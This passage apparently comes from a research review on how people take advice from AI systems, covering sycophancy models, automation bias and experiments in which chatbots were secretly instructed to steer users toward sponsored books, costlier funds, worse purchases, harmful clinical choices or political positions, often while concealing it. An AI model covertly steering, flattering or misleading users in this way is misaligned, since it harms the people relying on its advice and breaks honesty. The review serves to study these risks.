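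A small example shows the difference. A policy is equally likely to work or fail, and the listener hopes it works. The AI knows the answer. If the policy works, the AI says so. If it fails, the AI admits this half of the time and otherwise says that it works. (In Egorov and Sonin's model, the AI chooses how far to tilt, but here the tilt is fixed.)

The AI says "it works" whenever that is true, which is 50% of the time, and in half of the remaining cases, which is another 25%. A sophisticated listener who hears "it works" therefore puts the chance that it really does at

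0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25) ≈ 0.67

A naive listener takes the answer at face value and becomes certain. The results are:

| | Honest AI | Accommodating AI, sophisticated listener | Accommodating AI, naive listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the policy works, after hearing "it works" | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Belief that the policy works, after hearing "it fails" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average belief that the policy works | 50% | 50% | 75% |
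| Average squared error | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Like the rational listener in Crawford and Sobel's model, the sophisticated listener is right on average but loses information. The AI now says "It works" about both good policies and some bad ones, and the listener cannot tell them apart by discounting the advice. The naive listener does worse, with an average squared error of 0.25. Someone who ignored the AI and stayed at 50% would have the same error, so by this measure the advice did not help the naive listener.

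If a second naive listener hopes the policy fails and gets advice slanted the opposite way, their average belief that it works falls to 25%. The two listeners started with the same belief and consulted an AI that had the same facts in both cases, but they end up 50 percentage points apart.

Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when people's political preferences and their beliefs diverge. This is surprising, since we usually think of echo chambers as places where people hear what they already believe. The example suggests a reason. A naive listener who hopes the policy works and is already 90% sure that it does moves only ten points on hearing that it works, while one who hopes so but thinks the chance is 20% moves 80 points.

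In the model, better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, so the people who most need good advice get the worst. Greater sophistication helps listeners interpret the AI's messages, but it can backfire by making those messages less informative. Similarly, the coin-jar advisers exaggerated more to estimators who had received a warning.

Under the model, an auditor can also measure accommodation without knowing the truth, by separately varying what the AI is told about a user's preferences and beliefs. The pattern of answers then shows how strongly the AI responds to the facts. The audit of 21 AI models varied users' political stance, but a stance usually combines preferences and beliefs.

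### Slanted advice that still informs

A sycophantic adviser can still leave people better informed than no adviser. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what a company would earn. Participants first said which way they leaned, then either decided at once or chatted with a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. One version of the chatbot resembled ordinary commercial products, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

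The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with having no chat, talking to it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on decisions that had a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

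The likely explanation is that 38% of the considerations did not support the user's leaning. People have usually thought of some reasons for the choice they favour, so the opposing reasons are more likely to be new to them. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect, as this explanation implies, but even then it did not push people significantly further apart than having no chat.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared agreeable chatbots with disapproving ones rather than with no advice. The subject matter also differed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made some moral decisions, such as sharing money, but were never asked whether they had already treated someone badly. People may be more willing to accept a new argument about an investment than about their own conduct.

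The two studies seem to disagree more sharply about what users like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current products may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, people would give their best ratings to a chatbot moderately slanted in their favour, and lower ratings to one that disapproved of them or agreed too much.

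A low usefulness rating doesn't mean participants noticed the slant, though. They may simply have found the chatbot dull because it mostly repeated their own reasons back to them.

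## Whether people defer more to machines than to humans

People who assume that a machine has no motives may accept advice from a chatbot that they would question if a salesperson gave it. Others distrust machines and may ignore even good advice from them. Psychologists studied how people rely on machines long before chatbots existed, because pilots and plant operators sometimes followed faulty equipment.

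### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong prompt from the aid without checking it, or despite contradictory information. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Whenever they passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times, they had to press the right button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges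 never were.

The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

People can underrate an aid's reliability and still depend on it too much. These students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), but the number they followed was more strongly correlated with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments (0.66).

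Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true of the events on which the aid failed, not of all 100.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both errors largely by attention. Experts and beginners doing several tasks at once watch an instrument less closely if a usually reliable aid is also monitoring it. The joystick task created these conditions because it needed constant attention. But students with the aid kept the symbol on target no better than students without it, so any attention they took away from the gauges did not improve their steering.

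### From random faults to slant

The aid in this experiment failed at random and served nobody's interest, but omission errors probably occur with slanted advice too. A shopper who asks a chatbot to compare the two device-protection plans relies on it to mention liquid damage, and has no equivalent of the correct gauge that the students had in front of them.

Slant is also harder than random error to learn about from experience. An aid that fails at random makes mistakes of every kind, and its users can roughly estimate how often. A chatbot with one sponsor may be right about everything except that sponsor's products, so a user who checks its other answers will come to trust it on those products too. But someone who knows about the sponsor can predict which answers to doubt, and nobody can do that when errors are random.

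A track record helps people judge an adviser only if they find out what the right answers were. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. One version always argued for the correct answer and another always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow the chatbot that was always right more (67% of the time) than the one that was always wrong (21%). Without this feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

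Buyers often get feedback on a purchase late. Someone who buys the wrong laptop protection plan learns that it doesn't cover spills only after spilling coffee on the laptop.

Even prompt feedback can mislead people if the chatbot is wrong only occasionally. In the first experiment, 24 participants had four conversations with a chatbot that was right each time, then a fifth in which it argued for a wrong answer. On average, they moved strongly toward that answer. A chatbot that gives good advice except when a sponsor is paying would build up a similar record of mostly good advice.

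### What people say about machines and what they do

Researchers have named two opposite reactions to machines. Algorithm aversion is trusting a computer less than its performance deserves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Algorithm appreciation is preferring a computer's judgment to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore reported it in 2019.

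Findings depend partly on whether researchers ask people what they prefer or watch what they do. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a study in which people strongly preferred human experts to AI for decisions about health and money, especially health. In three experiments with 1,176 people and money at stake, reported in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) also found that most people chose a financial professional over ChatGPT when they could pick their adviser. But when Merkle assigned the adviser, people followed investment recommendations more often, and were more satisfied with them, when they came from ChatGPT.

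Kappes and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Participants preferred human advice, but human and AI advice influenced them about equally. Antipov (2026) reports these experiments in Russian in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). In two earlier experiments with a similar design, Musso and Kappes (2023), in *What is the role of preferences in learning from advice*, first asked people which kind of adviser they preferred. They then gave participants either AI or human advice over 26 or 32 rounds of a paid investment game to see how far it changed their decisions.

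Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. When choosing an adviser, they may know only whether it is labelled human or AI, but once they have read the advice, they can judge whether it makes sense. If Merkle is right, people who say they distrust AI have little protection against a slanted chatbot whose arguments sound sensible.

Bank advisers may use AI themselves. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to compare how customers responded to investment advice from AI alone and from AI together with a human adviser. Adding the human could make customers more willing to follow the advice, so a bank that wanted to sell a particular fund might gain by having an employee deliver the AI's recommendation.

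These experiments measure preference, satisfaction or influence. They don't show whether people can tell slanted advice from honest advice.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested how far a chatbot could steer people toward a fund that was certain to leave them with less money. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 were investors and the rest played advisers or banks.

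Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to put into an index fund every time. Only then did they see the fees of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each instalment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units and 3%. If the instalment is x, the amounts left after fees, before any growth, are

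A: 0.91 × (x − 2)

B: 0.97 × (x − 6)

A and B leave the investor with the same amount when x is about 66.7. Someone investing 45 units is left with 39.1 under A and 37.8 under B, while someone investing 100 is left with 89.2 under A and 91.2 under B. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so the same provider is better for a given investor whatever the index does and however much risk the investor likes.

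Some investors chose alone, while others first exchanged messages with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. With neutral instructions, the model picked the better provider in 99% of 1,000 test cases. In the experiment, however, its instructions were to "subtly steer" undecided investors toward one provider, drawn at random, without ever mentioning this.

A second version of the chatbot supposedly came from the investor's bank. Another participant represented the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which provider triggered it. Human advisers earned the same bonus, and investors knew no more about it than about the bank's. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, but a smaller group said they worked as financial advisers.

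The percentages of investors who chose the better provider were:

| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 |
| Lay adviser | 80.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Professional adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 | 43.8 |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. The neutral chatbot raised that share by about 24 points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one.

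Knowing about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Among investors whose chatbot promoted the worse provider, those with the bank's chatbot chose well 0.8 percentage points more often than those with the neutral one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +9 points, so the disclosure may have protected a few people but fell far short of undoing the harm. Unlike the coin-jar advisers, who exaggerated more after disclosure, the chatbot had the same instructions to steer in both versions. Investors could also have worked out which provider the bank favored, since a bank's chatbot is likely to recommend the provider that pays the bank.

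Lay advisers steered investors much less than the chatbots did, but professional advisers came closer. When professionals promoted the worse provider, 38.4% of investors chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined, which was not a significant difference. The experiment shows that a chatbot can be more persuasive than amateurs, but because only 200 investors had a professional adviser, it is uncertain whether chatbots are also more persuasive than professionals.

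One reason for caution is that investors lost very little by choosing badly. With average growth, choosing the wrong provider cost about 4 pence for someone who invested 45 units and about 6 pence for someone who invested 100. People choosing a pension might check the fees more carefully.

### Who gains and who loses

Advice affected large and small investors very differently. In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), the researchers point out that a biased chatbot can mislead even people who would have chosen well alone. The neutral chatbot's effect on the percentage choosing the better provider was:

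| Investors | No advice | Chatbot promoted the better provider | Chatbot promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested 67 or more (B is better) | 87.7 | 95.0 | 48.4 |
| Invested 66 or less (A is better) | 28.1 | 74.4 | 15.8 |

The larger investors scored higher on financial literacy, but that may not be the main reason they chose well without advice. Greubel and colleagues note that people may simply pick the lower management fee, as many do with real funds. This rule always leads to B, which is right for the larger investors and wrong for the smaller ones. Without advice, 88% of the larger investors and 72% of the smaller ones chose B. Many of the people whom the chatbot talked out of a good choice may therefore have been relying on the fee alone, without understanding why B was better for them.

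How often would such a chatbot have to promote the better provider to do more good than harm? If it does so in a share p of cases, the share of investors who choose well is

0.872p + 0.344(1 − p)

This exceeds 0.637, the share without advice, when p is above about 0.55. If a chatbot chose which provider to promote by coin toss, 61% of investors would choose well, slightly fewer than with no chatbot. For lay advisers the threshold is about 0.48, because their bad advice did less harm relative to the benefit of their good advice. These thresholds are approximate because each percentage has sampling error.

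By the same calculation, investors who put in 67 or more gain from the advice only if the chatbot promotes the better provider at least 84% of the time, while those who invested less gain if it does so at least 21% of the time. Advice that is mostly wrong can still help the second group because they would nearly always choose badly on their own.

A real sponsor would usually want the chatbot to promote the same provider to everyone. Suppose that 60% of investors are larger ones, roughly the same share as among those who chose alone, and that the chatbot always promotes A. The share of smaller investors who choose well then rises from 28% to 74%, while the share of larger investors who do so falls from 88% to 48%. The overall share falls only from 64% to about 59%, so the average hides most of the harm to larger investors.

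### Better arguments or trust in machines

Investors followed the chatbots' advice more than the lay advisers', but not necessarily because it came from a machine, since the advice itself also differed. Investors sent about as many messages to the chatbots as to the lay advisers, and both usually gave a clear recommendation. The chatbots mentioned fees more often (in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for human advisers), but the broad types of argument explained almost none of the difference in how much investors followed the advice.

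Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it which adviser was human. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7. Among conversations with the same rating, the chatbots' advantage shrank from 12 points to 2. This suggests investors responded to the quality of the argument, but GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' messages and may have rated its own style more highly. Ratings by another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the label, because investors always knew whether they were talking to a chatbot or a person.

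In Cheng and colleagues' research on flattering chatbots, the stated source of a reply made little difference to its influence. This finding and the results of Kappes and colleagues suggest that the machine label matters little once people have read the advice. Chatbots that argue better than humans can still influence people more. In the last of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a record of correct answers helped the chatbots more than the humans.

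Greubel and colleagues measured influence but did not ask investors whether they thought the advice was slanted. The investors were partly aware that the advice had affected them. On a five-point scale, they rated its influence at 3.39 for both chatbots and 2.83 for lay advisers, the same order as the actual effects. They were slightly less satisfied with the neutral chatbot when it promoted the worse provider (3.75 out of 5) than when it promoted the better one (4.08).

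Lower satisfaction is weak evidence that investors noticed the slant. The chatbot may have argued less convincingly for the worse provider, or investors may have been less sure of their choice. A rating of 3.75 is also well above the middle of the scale, and most of the investors who gave these ratings had just chosen the worse provider.

Asking about slant would not have been enough to measure sensitivity to it, because every chatbot in the experiment was instructed to promote a provider. The researchers would also have needed a chatbot instructed only to find the best provider for each investor.

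### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People who admit they don't know an answer have a reason to look further before acting. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit this when an AI offers them an answer. Their five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Those with access to AI saw answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that was nearly always wrong about these details.

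In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. But across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered only 9.2% correctly. Since accuracy was lower with AI, some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone, rather than using the AI only when they had no answer.

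Money helped somewhat. In a later experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and saw a reminder of this before every question:

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But at these rates, someone with AI would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it and nothing for someone who declined every question.

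The effect occurred even when people had not asked for help. When the AI's answers appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI. Many search engines now show AI answers automatically.

Marcoccia and colleagues connect their results with automation bias and contrast them with the low weight that people give to advice in ordinary experiments. But people in those experiments have usually committed to an estimate before getting advice, while Marcoccia's participants could only guess at many of the film questions. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so a confident stranger might have had the same effect.

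Participants' confidence shows that they often failed to notice errors, but the wrong answers were mistakes that favoured nobody, so the experiments did not test whether people notice slant. An adviser with something to sell could exploit the same habit of accepting the first fluent answer, because a shopper who does so won't look for a second opinion.

### More trusted and more agreeable

Unlike the cockpit and film experiments, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined a decision with no correct answer. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

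Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and more rational, by 0.98. They also rated it as more sycophantic, by 0.63. An analysis of the conversations was consistent with the last rating, since 87% of the chatbots affirmed what the participant planned to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers.

Yet donations did not differ significantly between any of the groups. They averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The data are compatible with the chatbot lowering donations by up to £8 relative to a human adviser, or raising them by up to £3.

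This doesn't show that people can resist a chatbot they trust, because the chatbot wasn't told to push them in either direction. When the advisers suggested an amount, the chatbots averaged £36.70 and the humans £35.90. When the researchers put the decision to the same model directly, it allocated the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tests. It seems to have adapted its suggestions to the people it was talking to, so testing the model alone would have given a poor idea of the advice they received.

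The participants also rated how manipulative their adviser seemed, which comes closer to measuring suspicion than anything in Greubel and colleagues' experiment. The more an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative it seemed, and the correlation was about the same for chatbots (−0.41) and people (−0.40). But neither kind of adviser had a hidden aim. Without a comparison group whose adviser was trying to manipulate them, the ratings can show what makes people suspicious but not whether the suspicion is justified.

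## Experiments with chatbots given a hidden aim

Greubel and colleagues did not ask investors whether they noticed the chatbot steering them, but other researchers have asked participants this or counted those who raised the suspicion themselves.

### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, to receive after the study. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models. For each request, the chatbot retrieved the five closest matches, and the researchers' software marked one at random as sponsored. The sponsored book was therefore as likely to suit the participant as any of the other four, and someone who chose without any influence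 would pick it about 20% of the time.

On the search page, sponsored books came first in the results. In the placement condition, a chatbot also showed them first but described every book neutrally. In the other three conditions, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. Under open persuasion, the instructions went no further. Under concealed persuasion, the model also had to keep participants from noticing. Under labelled persuasion, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label. ("Open" describes only the instructions to the model, since participants in that condition knew nothing about them.)

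About 400 people took part in each condition. The results, in percentages and percentage points, were:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4 | 2.9 | −1.2 |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8 | 3.6 | −3.2 |
| Chatbot, open persuasion | 61.2 | 17.9 | about −5 |
| Chatbot, labelled persuasion | 55.5 | 35.1 | −5.0 |
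| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7 | 9.5 | about −5 |

Listing sponsored books first had little effect on which books people chose, either on the search page or in the chat. When the chatbots were instructed to persuade, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled, and the five models were about equally effective. The experiment did not compare the chatbots with a human salesperson, but in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, paid human advisers steered investors less than chatbots did.

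Under open persuasion, the models used superlatives and emotional language for almost every sponsored book and almost no other. They also raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly, and wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored one. They rarely made things up. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model did more to play down the alternatives. The models adapted to each conversation, so this doesn't prove that playing down the alternatives persuaded people. A shopper would find this tactic hard to spot, because a flat description may just mean that the book is dull.

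### How the detection score works

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who said yes named the products they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of named products that were sponsored, averaged over everyone in the condition, with people who reported no bias counted as zero.

The score therefore multiplies two different things, noticing and naming. Under open persuasion, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored:

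0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

When the chatbot concealed its attempt to persuade, 14.6% of people reported bias, and 68.0% of the products they named were sponsored. So most people who noticed the steering could also identify what the chatbot was promoting.

Counting "no bias" as zero makes sense only when there is bias to find. In a condition without promotion, people who correctly reported no bias would get the same score as people who missed blatant promotion in another condition. Salvi and colleagues had no condition without promotion, since even the search page promoted some books by listing them first. The experiment therefore provides no clean false-alarm rate, meaning how often people report bias when there is none.

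The placement condition comes closest, because the chatbot there described all the books alike. Its detection score was 3.6%, and 37.6% of the products that people named were sponsored, so about 10% of participants must have reported bias. If those reports were all false alarms, d′ would be about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.25 for concealed persuasion. Both are higher than the d′ of 0.20 for telling lies from truths by a stranger's manner, though the second is only slightly higher. The real figures are probably a little higher still, because some participants in the placement condition had presumably noticed the order of the books. If they had all guessed at random, only 20% of the products they named would have been sponsored.

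Against the same rough baseline of placement alone, open persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points and the share reporting bias by about 13. Concealed persuasion raised them by 14 points and about 5, so both effects were about 60% smaller. The models seem to have hidden the slant mainly by slanting less. They tailored their pitch to the participant less often, cast less doubt on the other books and described those books more fully. A sponsor who wanted a chatbot's slant to go unnoticed would have had to give up much of its influence, although a 14-point increase is still large.

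Labelled persuasion produced the highest detection score, but 35.1% is low for people who had been warned and could see the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have understood the situation and answered "no" because they don't call it bias when a shop says openly what it is promoting. The score doesn't distinguish these participants from those who missed the connection.

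### Satisfaction and second thoughts

People who used any of the chatbots, including the ones working for a sponsor, were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page. But they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the condition, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. But the software had picked the sponsored books at random from among good matches, so a participant who chose one usually lost very little. People might have been just as willing to keep a sponsored book if they had not cared much which one they got.

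Next, the researchers explained the experiment, told participants which books had been sponsored, and let them decide again. In the persuasion condition, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points from roughly 35%, so about one in seven of those who had first kept it changed their minds. The drop was just as large among participants who had seen the labels all along, so they evidently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. They may have ignored the labels, or they may have been more put off by learning that they had been subjects in an experiment on manipulation than by learning that a book was sponsored.

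### Seeing a brand without seeing an advertisement

An older experiment shows that people can read a promotion closely and still not recognise it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 Americans spend about half an hour with a chatbot on everyday tasks such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter. A third of them used a chatbot without advertising. For another third, the chatbot's answers included favourable mentions of products, chosen to match the topic and what it had inferred about the person. The rest got the same kind of advertising, with a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained it. On average, the chatbot promoted something about eight times per conversation.

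Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of people who got advertising noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer thought of them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had named two online course providers because they were popular. This was reasonable, since chatbots without sponsors also recommend well-known brands.

About half of the people whose chatbot had the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it. The paper's introduction says they noticed no ads, which overstates the result, because many of them had seen the products. Only four people clicked on the link. Around 18 instead asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. When one of them asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no. This was literally true, because the sponsors were imaginary, but the participant felt misled.

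Participants rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled advertising the most credible and helpful, above GPT-4o without advertising. Some mistook the sponsors' links for references. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ranking could be partly due to chance. Labelling the advertising lowered GPT-4o's ratings on every quality the researchers asked about.

Participants mostly turned against the advertising once they reached the questions about products and ads. The questions may have helped them recognise what they had already seen, and the same may be true of the 22.3% who reported bias in the book experiment.

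### Advisers that promote a worse option

Unlike the sponsored books, the options that chatbots promoted in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) were bad ones. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others considered emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Every situation had one best option and three worse ones. For purchases, the worse options were a product that didn't exist, an excessive one, and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. For emotional problems, they were avoiding the problem, venting and blaming oneself.

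Participants rated the four options, talked to one of three AI advisers for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral adviser had instructions to help them. The second had a hidden aim of getting them to prefer one of the worse options. The third had the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics for achieving it. All three had a profile of the participant's personality.

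The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a revised version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the advisers with a hidden aim multiplied participants' odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight. The share who preferred it rose by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and up to 20 for emotional problems. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reports that people chose worse options five to eight times more often, which confuses odds with frequency. If 20% of people would prefer a worse option anyway, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by five gives odds of 1.25, or 56% of people, which is less than three times as many.

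The published estimates are also more reliable than those in the 2025 version, which are inconsistent. Participants with the neutral adviser moved to a worse purchase in 35.8% of cases according to its abstract, but 28.3% according to its results section. Either way, people sometimes switched to a worse purchase without anybody steering them. They also moved to the best purchase in 31.7% of cases with the neutral adviser, but in only about 5% with the other advisers.

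Adding psychological tactics did not reliably increase the effect. The adviser given these tactics mostly used pleasant ones, such as charm and making people feel good, and seldom tried to make them feel guilty. A model given only a goal evidently produced persuasive enough arguments without them.

Sabour and colleagues asked participants for feedback but did not ask whether the adviser might have had ulterior motives. Some brought it up anyway:

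| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of ulterior motives | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: called the adviser helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of ulterior motives | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

Most people rated the advisers as helpful even when the advisers had been working against them, so a company that looked only at these ratings would have seen little wrong. Some of these people may still have noticed the slant, since someone can find an adviser useful and also suspect it of selling something.

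Here the neutral adviser provides a false-alarm rate. The groups had about 40 people each, and the percentages for purchases correspond to 5 people who suspected the adviser with only a hidden aim, 11 who suspected the one that also had tactics, and nobody who suspected the neutral one. All 16 suspicions were correct. d′ can't be calculated when the false-alarm rate is zero, but a common correction that adds half a case to each count gives about 1.2 without tactics and 1.7 with them. One false alarm would have reduced these figures to about 0.7 and 1.3, so they are very uncertain. Still, people who volunteered a suspicion about a purchase were far more discerning than the low percentages suggest, but they needed a lot of evidence before they would mention it.

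For emotional problems, d′ was only about 0.5 with either adviser, and the differences between the groups were not significant. People know that someone might want to sell them a fitness tracker, but it is much harder to see why anyone would want them to avoid a friend after a fight, so they have less reason to look for a motive.

### Doctors and data analysts

Participants in these experiments knew little about the choices they faced, and experts might do better. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested 225 physicians from 42 countries on real, anonymised cases in neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician unknowingly worked with the same model under two sets of instructions. The model steered them towards the correct option on some decisions and towards a harmful one on others. A panel of experts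 had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Model steered towards correct options | Model steered towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were harmful | 2% | 49% |
| Decisions that were correct | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision under the model's influence, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. The other 49 noticed something, but only two physicians in the study reported suspecting that it was steering them. The others who noticed something may have thought the AI was unreliable, which would lead a careful doctor to double-check some of its suggestions but not to look for a pattern in them.

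These figures exclude the 35 physicians who made no harmful decision with the steering model. If some of them resisted because they noticed the slant, noticing was more common and more useful than it appears from the other 190.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested a subtler kind of slant. They had 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four of the choices in the analysis had two defensible answers. For each, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the favoured answer 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

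Both answers were defensible, so no single specialist made a mistake by agreeing. The slant is visible only across specialists, whose analyses followed the coin flips. It also affected the policy. The agent's view of the final recommendation had no significant direct effect, but the four earlier coin flips and the one for the recommendation together predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

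Afterwards, more than half of the specialists considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may still have known that it influenced them, since an expert who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as the reason without saying where it came from. But anyone reading these explanations would have learned almost nothing about whether the agent was slanted.

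### Political slant

People have their own political opinions to compare with a chatbot's, and the hostile media effect suggests they should quickly notice when it leans the other way. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Its instructions made it lean left, lean right or stay neutral, and participants didn't know that it might lean either way.

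In one task, they played a mayor dividing the remaining city budget among four areas. They made a first allocation, got the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and decided again. When the chatbot leaned the opposite way from the participant's party, the average changes in percentage points were:

| | Democrats, right-leaning chatbot | Republicans, left-leaning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
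| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Partisans moved money towards the other side's priorities after a conversation of 3 to 20 messages with the chatbot. Nearly half had asked for its opinion on the budget.

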